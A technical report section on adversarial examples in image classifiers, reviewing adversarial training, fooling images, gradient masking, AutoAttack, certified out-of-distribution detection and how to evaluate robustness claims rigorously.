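A deep network has no exact formula for the worst perturbation, so training has to use an approximate attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used one step of the fast gradient sign method and gave equal weight to the original and altered digits. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network's average confidence on the digits it misclassified was 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would have missed many of these errors.

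Training on random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations barely helped. A network trained with random changes of plus or minus ε to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely move an image in a direction that fools the network.

Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues report that it cut their network's error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version's from 1.14% to 0.78%. They note that a linear classifier can't keep its output constant around each training image and still separate the classes, whereas a network with enough hidden units can.

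The 17.9% figure comes from the same one-step attack that was used in training. One-step attacks can make a network look more robust than it is, so training with many steps of projected gradient descent became the standard method. In Borji's tests, a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training had 45% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for an undefended one.

### Recognisable images from robust networks

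Gradient ascent from noise on an ordinary network mostly produces unrecognisable images. On an adversarially trained network, it often produces recognisable objects, and Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used this to generate images with a classifier.

The dog classifier from the section on non-robust features shows how this could happen. A typical dog scores 1 for shape and only 0.1 for texture, but the most accurate linear classifier gives texture 250 times the weight of shape. Its logit gap in favour of "dog" is

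2 · (shape + 250 · texture)

Gradient ascent from an image that scores zero on both texture and shape changes mostly the texture. A texture score of 0.01 is enough for 99% confidence, and the image still has almost no dog shape.

Suppose an attacker can change each score by up to 0.5 during training. The attacker can turn a dog's texture score of 0.1 into −0.4, so relying on texture makes the classifier worse. A dog's typical shape score falls only from 1 to 0.5, so it remains useful. If the classifier drops texture and keeps the same weight on shape, gradient ascent has to raise the shape score to 2.3 to reach 99% confidence. That is more than twice an average dog's score, so the image has to acquire a strong dog shape.

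This doesn't show that an adversarially trained network has no fooling images. Gradient ascent follows one path from each starting image, and an evolutionary search or a search over sparse dots can reach different images. Adversarial training also doesn't constrain how the network classifies images farther than ε from a photograph. In the example above, it removed the texture shortcut everywhere only because the classifier was linear, whereas a deep network can ignore a pattern in images close to photographs and still respond to it in static.

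Borji's inverted attack always succeeded on an adversarially trained network, which is a reason for caution, though he didn't test whether people could recognise the images. A stronger test would be to use several kinds of search to find images the network classifies with high confidence, and then ask people what they see in them.

### Results by defence and attack

In the table, "not tested" means that the studies described above for that defence report no such test.

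| Defence | Small perturbations | Random noise | Optimised unrecognisable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, MNIST, 2014 | Not tested | Not tested | Fails: median confidence 99.15% on the last network |
| Extra class, ImageNet, 2014 | Not tested | Not tested | CPPN median falls from 88.1% to 11.7%; static not tested |
| Extra class, ImageNet, 2025 (final layer only) | Not tested | Not tested | Weakens static on ResNet-50; SPOOF succeeds on all three networks |
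| RBF network, MNIST | 55.4% errors, with 1.2% average confidence | No confident errors | Not tested |
| Confidence threshold | Detects DeepFool; fails against many-step gradient sign | Detects most of it on some networks, none on another | Fails |
| OpenMax | Fails when the attack uses its class averages | Rejected both images tried | Rejects some existing images; fails when the attack uses its class averages |
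| Training on optimised noise (ACET) | Lowers confidence; effect on labels not tested | Lowest possible confidence | Works near the training noise; partly fails on brightened noise |
| Density models with a guarantee | Cannot correct the label | Low confidence guaranteed in certified regions | Same guarantee in those regions, none outside them |
| Generative model tested in 2014, MNIST | 97.5% errors | Not tested | Not tested |
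| Adversarial training | One-step errors fall from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST; 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Not tested | Inverted attack always succeeds on CIFAR-10; recognisability not tested |

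## How should the attacks be used to test a defence?

If an attack finds a perturbation within the budget that makes the network mislabel a photograph, the network isn't robust on that photograph. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the search may have been too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack may lower the measurement.

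A baseline attack is one that researchers run on every defence for comparison. If a defence fails under it, the claim of robustness is false, but surviving it is only weak evidence of robustness. Many researchers have treated survival as stronger evidence than it is. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 testing guide, most papers proposing defences are soon shown to be wrong.

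A test also needs a precise claim, such as "90% accuracy under any L∞ change of up to 0.031, even if the attacker knows the weights and the defence". An attacker who makes larger changes may learn something useful about the network but hasn't refuted this claim. The defender may keep secret information that is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the outputs, such as new random numbers drawn for each image, but not the design of the defence.

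### From noise to an adaptive attack

For small perturbations, a researcher can run five tests on the same photographs with the same budget, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Add matched noise, with at least 10,000 random draws per photograph. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a sound network should lose little accuracy.
2. Take one gradient step with the fast gradient sign method. This fools most undefended networks, but some defences stop it almost completely and still fail against other attacks.
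3. Take many steps with projected gradient descent, from about ten random starting points. Then double the number of steps to check that accuracy doesn't fall further.
4. Run AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks with fixed settings.
5. Design an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about how it works.

Testing should start with random noise because it takes little compute and can't go wrong in the way a gradient search can. But noise is very unlikely to find rare errors. If a network fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

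The adaptive attack matters most, and it has no fixed procedure. The researcher has to work out why existing attacks might fail against the defence, then change the loss, the gradient or the starting point to address those reasons. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls tests without such an attack "of very limited utility".

### A test that contradicts itself

Suppose a researcher tests a defended network on 1,000 photographs and gets the following results. The figures are invented.

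| Test | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 90% |
| Matched noise | 880 | 88% |
| One gradient step | 700 | 70% |
| Many gradient steps | 750 | 75% |

We would expect the small drop under noise, but the last two figures show that something is wrong with the test. An attack with many steps can begin with the same single step and keep the result if it works, so it should succeed on every photograph where the single step succeeds. Here, the longer attack failed on at least 50 photographs where the single step succeeded. The network was only 70% accurate under the single-step attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 70%, not 75%.

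The cause may be a simple mistake in the step size. Ten steps of ε/20 cover only half the budget, while very large steps can jump back and forth past the adversarial images. Or the defence may be masking its gradients, so that following them doesn't lead to adversarial images. The researcher can plot the loss after each step to see whether it rises, try other step sizes and starting points, and run an attack that uses no gradients. A repaired attack might leave accuracy at 69% or reduce it to zero, and we can't tell which from the original figures.

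Even 70% is too high if the two attacks succeeded on different photographs. Of the 900 photographs that the network had labelled correctly, it mislabelled 200 after the one-step attack, 150 after the many-step attack and 20 after noise was added. Suppose 90 photographs were mislabelled after both attacks, and 10 only after noise. The three tests together then caused errors on 200 + 150 − 90 + 10 = 270 photographs, so robust accuracy is at most 63%.

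An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, because a real attacker can try them all and use whichever works. Reporting the result of the strongest single attack overstates robustness whenever another attack succeeds on different images. (The ten photographs that only noise fooled would be a further warning, since a good gradient search should have found those errors too.)

### The four parts of AutoAttack

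Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that researchers wouldn't have to tune each attack by hand. It combines:

1. APGD-CE, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It takes 100 steps to increase the cross-entropy loss for the correct label.
2. APGD-T, the same search with a different loss. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, choosing those with the highest scores on the original image.
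3. FAB-T, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of the nine classes. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the network's output scores. It makes 5,000 queries per image and needs no gradients.

The two APGD attacks start with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget. After 22 of the 100 steps, the program checks whether at least three quarters of those steps raised the loss. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It repeats this check at shorter and shorter intervals, so the search gradually narrows. It also halves the step size if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved at that check.

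APGD-T uses its own loss because cross-entropy can fail when a network is very confident. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the defender multiplies them all by 1,000. No label changes, but softmax now gives the other two classes probabilities too small for a computer to store. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero, and the attack can't move. The difference of logits ratio avoids this:

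DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. For 2,000, 1,000 and 0, it is still −0.5. The loss is positive only when the classifier's label is wrong. The targeted version in AutoAttack replaces the highest other logit with the target's logit and uses a slightly different denominator.

The table gives some of Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of about 8/255. Each figure is the accuracy left after the attack. Madry and colleagues (2018) used adversarial training with projected gradient descent, while Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020) proposed other defences.

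| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

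(Pang and colleagues had two networks in the comparison, and this is the less robust one.)

No single attack would have been enough. APGD-CE barely affected the network by Pang and colleagues, but changing the loss and targeting specific classes reduced its accuracy to zero. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB-T left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy the most despite using the least information, which strongly suggests gradient masking. Accuracy under the combined attacks was lower still, because the others fooled some images that Square Attack missed.

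Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the network's original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For the remaining network, the two accuracies differed by only 0.03 points, and the original test had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation than AutoAttack.

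AutoAttack is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images at several L∞ budgets and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety. The fixed settings prevent a researcher from accidentally choosing a weak attack, but they also prevent AutoAttack from adapting to a new defence. Croce and Hein themselves recommend it as a minimum test. Scionis and colleagues showed that newer combinations of minimum-distance attacks can find errors that AutoAttack misses.

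### When the gradient misleads the attack

Gradient masking was the main reason defences of the late 2010s looked better than they were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues report completely breaking six of these, leaving 0% to 9% accuracy, and partly breaking the seventh.

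They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence, and describe three ways it happens:

- A step such as rounding has no useful gradient. The attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- A random step changes the gradient each time. The attacker can average the gradients over many random draws.
- A very long computation makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control. The attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem in terms of different variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole computation.

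The three-pixel classifier from the beginning shows how the smooth approximation works. It labelled (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) as A because g(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.4 was 0.6. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent does not change the image.

The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the label, but computes the gradient as if rounding did nothing. This restores the old gradient of (1, −2, 2). A step of 0.16 against the sign of each component gives (0.04, 0.66, 0.74), which rounds to (0, 0.7, 0.7). At that point, g is −0.4, so the label changes to B. Without the defence, a step just above 0.12 was enough. Rounding made the classifier only slightly more robust, even though an ordinary gradient attack would have found no errors at any budget.

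Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. They used it, averaging over random draws, or both, to get these results:

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, including JPEG compression | ImageNet | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
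| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make an image more probable before classifying it.

The original results for thermometer encoding suggested that the white-box attack was weak. With adversarial training, the defence had 80% accuracy under that attack but only 67% on images made against a different network, even though the white-box attacker had more information. Under the new attack, thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy, probably because training against a weak attack had not prepared it for a stronger one.

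Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims. Two years later, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network from Madry's group to 44.04%, a small correction compared with how far the accuracy of the masked defences fell.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

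- One gradient step fools more images than many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- An attack with no limit on distance still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more errors.

Any of these five signs can also come from a badly run attack, so seeing one doesn't prove that the defence is at fault. A defence that shows none of them may still fail, because the signs don't cover every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues said when they published them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

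*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds other checks that help show whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. One is to remove the defence and run the same attack. If it still fails, the attack is faulty. With a randomised defence, the researcher can fix the random numbers, confirm that the attack now works, and then bring the randomness back gradually. The guide also recommends making adversarial images on a similar network without the defence and trying them on the defended one, since the defended network's masked gradients can't interfere with how those images are made.

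### What has to happen at a large budget

Some levels of robust accuracy are impossible for any defence. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and each is therefore at most 0.5 from the middle.

The classifier gives the grey image only one label. With ten equally common classes, that label is correct for 10% of the test images, so accuracy at this budget must fall to 10% or below. If a researcher measures 40%, the attack has missed errors that anyone could produce without a computer search, by replacing each test image with the grey one.

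A budget of 1 allows the attacker to replace any image with any other, so accuracy should be zero for every network that uses more than one label. Accuracy should fall steadily to zero as the budget grows, and a flat stretch well above zero is a reason to check the attack for a fault.

The limit for a particular dataset may be much lower. On CIFAR-10, noise with an L∞ norm of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. On MNIST, half of all digits are within an L2 distance of 9 of an image from another class, so no network can classify most digits correctly when perturbations of that size are allowed.

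A system that can reject images could reject the grey image every time, and a researcher who counts rejection as a success would then report 100% robustness to it. The 10% limit still applies to the share of images labelled correctly. Reporting correct labels, wrong labels and rejections separately avoids confusing rejections with correct labels.

### Testing a claim to reject unrecognisable images

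A fooling image has no correct label, so robust accuracy doesn't apply to it. Researchers instead measure how often the system accepts such images and how confident it is. The results depend heavily on where the images come from.

A fixed set of random noise images is the easiest test to use, and it makes comparisons simple because every network gets the same images. However, it doesn't involve searching for images that the network would accept. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) measured the effect of such a search in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network separated uniform noise from real photographs with an AUROC of 90.8%. After an attacker changed each noise value by at most 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps, the AUROC fell to 56.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

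Stored fooling images test only whether an old attack transfers to a new defence, because they were not designed to defeat that defence. OpenMax, for example, rejected some stored images but failed against images designed to fool it.

In the most informative test, the researcher optimises new images against the defended system, including its rule for rejecting images. A detector can look perfect until the attacker adds it to the objective, as the Mahalanobis detector did in Borji's experiments. The researcher should also use several search methods, since each may find different images.

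Gradient masking affects these tests as well. An accurate network can't be flat everywhere near a photograph, because it has to distinguish between classes, but every unit in a layer may output zero near noise, which makes the gradient exactly zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used 500 steps and five restarts, and added images transferred from other networks. Leaving out the transferred images would have greatly overstated the robustness of some defences.

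A fair comparison before and after a defence also needs the same number of queries each time, which the retraining test with SPOOF lacked.

### Two ways to score a detector

AUROC is the chance that an ordinary image scores higher than an abnormal one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can have a high AUROC and still be far too confident about abnormal images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues showed handwritten letters to networks trained only on digits. The ordinary network classified the letters as digits with an average confidence of 91.5%, yet its AUROC was 88.0% because most real digits scored even higher. A user who saw only the AUROC wouldn't know how confident the network was on letters.

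The false-positive rate at 95% detection, often written FPR95, describes a detector with a fixed threshold. In this report's terms, the researcher sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass, then counts the share of abnormal images that also pass. Lower is better. (Some papers define detection the other way round, as catching 95% of the abnormal images, and then count how many ordinary images the detector wrongly rejects.)

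Two hypothetical detectors show why both measures are useful. With each detector, 95% of ordinary photographs have a confidence above 50%, so the threshold is 50%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on noise images | 90% of them score below every photograph, 10% score above every photograph | All score 55% |
| Photographs that score above 55% | Not needed | 90% |
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
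| FPR95 | 10% | 100% |

Detectors A and B have the same AUROC, but A rejects nine noise images out of ten while B accepts them all. Even detector A would do little to stop an attacker, who could draw new noise until one image passed, which would take ten attempts on average. An average over a test set measures the risk from accidental inputs. For a deliberate attack, the researcher has to report whether a search succeeds, for which labels and after how many queries.

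### A guarantee for the worst case

A proof avoids the problem of weak attacks. Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate an upper limit on a network's confidence on any image within L∞ distance ε of a given abnormal image. They use interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range it could take and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer.

Suppose a network receives two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. One hidden unit outputs x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and zero otherwise. Another does the same for x₂ − x₁. The gap between the two logits is the sum of these outputs.

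1. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each hidden unit outputs between 0 and 0.2.
3. Adding the upper limits gives a gap of at most 0.4, and softmax turns this into a confidence of at most 60%.

The true maximum is lower because the two units can't both be positive, so the gap never exceeds 0.2 and the confidence never exceeds 55%. The method doesn't account for this connection, so its limit is valid but loose. An attack finds a confidence that the network actually gives but may miss a higher one, so the true worst case lies between the attack's result and the method's limit.

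Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), lowers this calculated limit during training around images from a large general collection. The table gives the AUROC for unaltered photographs from an unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC after those photographs are attacked, and the guaranteed minimum. Outlier Exposure trains for low confidence on other images but doesn't account for attacks. ACET, described in the previous section, trains on attacked images.

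| Training | House-number network, CIFAR-10 images, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 images, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| | Unaltered / attacked / guaranteed | Unaltered / attacked / guaranteed |
| Ordinary | 95.2% / 11.1% / 0% | 84.3% / 13.0% / 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0% / 62.5% / 0% | 92.4% / 11.0% / 0% |
| ACET | 100.0% / 99.5% / 0% | 90.7% / 74.5% / 0% |
| GOOD | 99.7% / 98.4% / 98.1% | 85.6% / 48.2% / 42.3% |

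A guarantee of 0% doesn't mean that an attacker can reach 0%. ACET performed well under these attacks and may be more robust than GOOD on the CIFAR-10 task, but nobody can prove that with this method. For the house-number network with GOOD, the attacked and guaranteed figures are nearly equal, so a stronger attack couldn't lower the attacked figure much further within this budget.

The results for CIFAR-10 are much weaker, partly because the images in CIFAR-100 look more like the training data. The general collection used in training also contained some objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, so this version of GOOD applied the worst-case limit only to the easiest 80% of the images in that collection. Applying it to all of them raised the guarantee from 42.3% to 54.2%, but lowered the AUROC on unaltered images from 85.6% to 70.0%.

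GOOD had little effect on accuracy on ordinary photographs. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 90.1% correctly, the same as with ordinary training. A network trained with the same kind of interval calculation to guarantee robustness to small perturbations had labelled only 71.2% correctly, at a slightly smaller perturbation budget. Guaranteeing low confidence is probably easier because the network can respond the same way to every image near an abnormal one, while near a photograph it still has to tell the classes apart.

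The guarantee covers only a small region around each image in the test set. For uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the version with the limit on all images guarantees an AUROC of 99.0%, but only for changes of up to 0.01. A search that starts from noise can make larger changes and leave the region. SPOOF's images of dots on black lie outside the region around a plain black image, because a single bright dot changes a pixel value by far more than 0.01.

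Even inside the region, the guarantee can be nearly useless. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, GOOD separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%. Under attack, the AUROC fell to 53.8%, and the guaranteed minimum was 3.3%.

### Two papers that tested both kinds of image

Few papers test one defence against both fooling images and small perturbations. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) tested both on a network that compares an image with stored patterns and raises the match to a power. At low powers, the network behaves like an ordinary ReLU network. They report that at high powers, a search for images that fit a class produces meaningful digits instead of unrecognisable images.

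This is the right kind of test for fooling images, because the search runs against the defended model. However, it covers only one kind of search and uses only MNIST. Whether the images are meaningful also depends on what people see in them.

Their evidence on small perturbations is harder to use. They found that images made against low-power models fail to fool high-power ones, but this only tests transfer, and an attacker with access to the high-power model could attack it directly. They also moved images to the high-power model's own decision boundary and found that the results looked ambiguous, with features of both classes. This test uses the defended model, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy at a stated perturbation budget. High powers could also make gradients extremely small or large, so a modern evaluation would need gradient-free attacks, AutoAttack and an attack adapted to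 the power function.

In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) argue that small networks with strong regularisation resist both kinds of image. They mainly use weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and weights stored with very few bits. They claim to be the first to defend against fooling images without an RBF network, but they overlook OpenMax and the retraining by Nguyen and colleagues.

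Their test with fooling images optimises images against each defended network, starting from faint noise and taking 100 gradient steps towards each of the ten classes. For every class on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this produced images that adversarially trained networks by Madry and colleagues classified with 100% confidence. A few of the MNIST images were almost readable as digits, but most were unrecognisable. This is clear evidence that robustness to small perturbations doesn't prevent fooling images.

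On Galloway and colleagues' own networks, the same kind of search reached only 35% to 78% confidence on MNIST and 29% to 54% on CIFAR-10, and the images looked more like real digits and objects. These results are encouraging but not enough to show that the defence works. The search used few steps and one type of starting image, so a longer or different search might still succeed.

Low confidence can also be misleading on its own. Weight decay tends to shrink the logits, which lowers confidence on every image. The CIFAR-10 network labelled only 56% of ordinary photographs correctly, so its confidence in them may have been low too. Galloway and colleagues don't report an AUROC or a false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether a threshold would separate the fooling images from photographs.

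The small-perturbation test on CIFAR-10 used 50 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. The network kept 72% of its original accuracy, but that was only 56%, so its robust accuracy was about 40%, compared with 45.8% for the larger network by Madry and colleagues on the same test. The smaller network was trained with both weight decay and 20-step adversarial training, so the result doesn't show what weight decay achieves by itself.

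The ImageNet test used only the fast gradient sign method. That is a weak test of robustness, but it was enough to show that low-precision weights gave no useful protection. At a budget of two brightness steps, every network had an error rate of at least 96.8%, and a stronger attack could only have made the results worse.

The one-step attack was appropriate in another of their experiments, which used a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, because extra steps don't make the attack stronger against a linear classifier. A version of the classifier with weight decay kept 81.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.1.

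By the standards above, Galloway and colleagues tested fooling images better than most, because they attacked the defended networks directly. Neither paper shows that a single defence withstands strong attacks of both kinds.

### What RobustBench measures

Results from different papers are hard to compare, and can be misleading, when each group chooses its own attacks. Croce and Hein compared 25 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. The network with the highest reported robust accuracy, 68.7%, had only 36.45% under AutoAttack and dropped from first place to seventeenth. The best result under AutoAttack was 59.53%.

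RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies a common test to defended models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that it covered more than 120 of them that year. For each model, the leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which is lower if another attack has succeeded on images that AutoAttack missed. Because AutoAttack can miss such images, small differences in rank deserve caution.

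An AutoAttack score covers small changes to photographs that have a correct label. It doesn't measure how confident a network is about static, whether it can reject an image with no object, or whether its prediction changes when a larger perturbation has turned one object into another.
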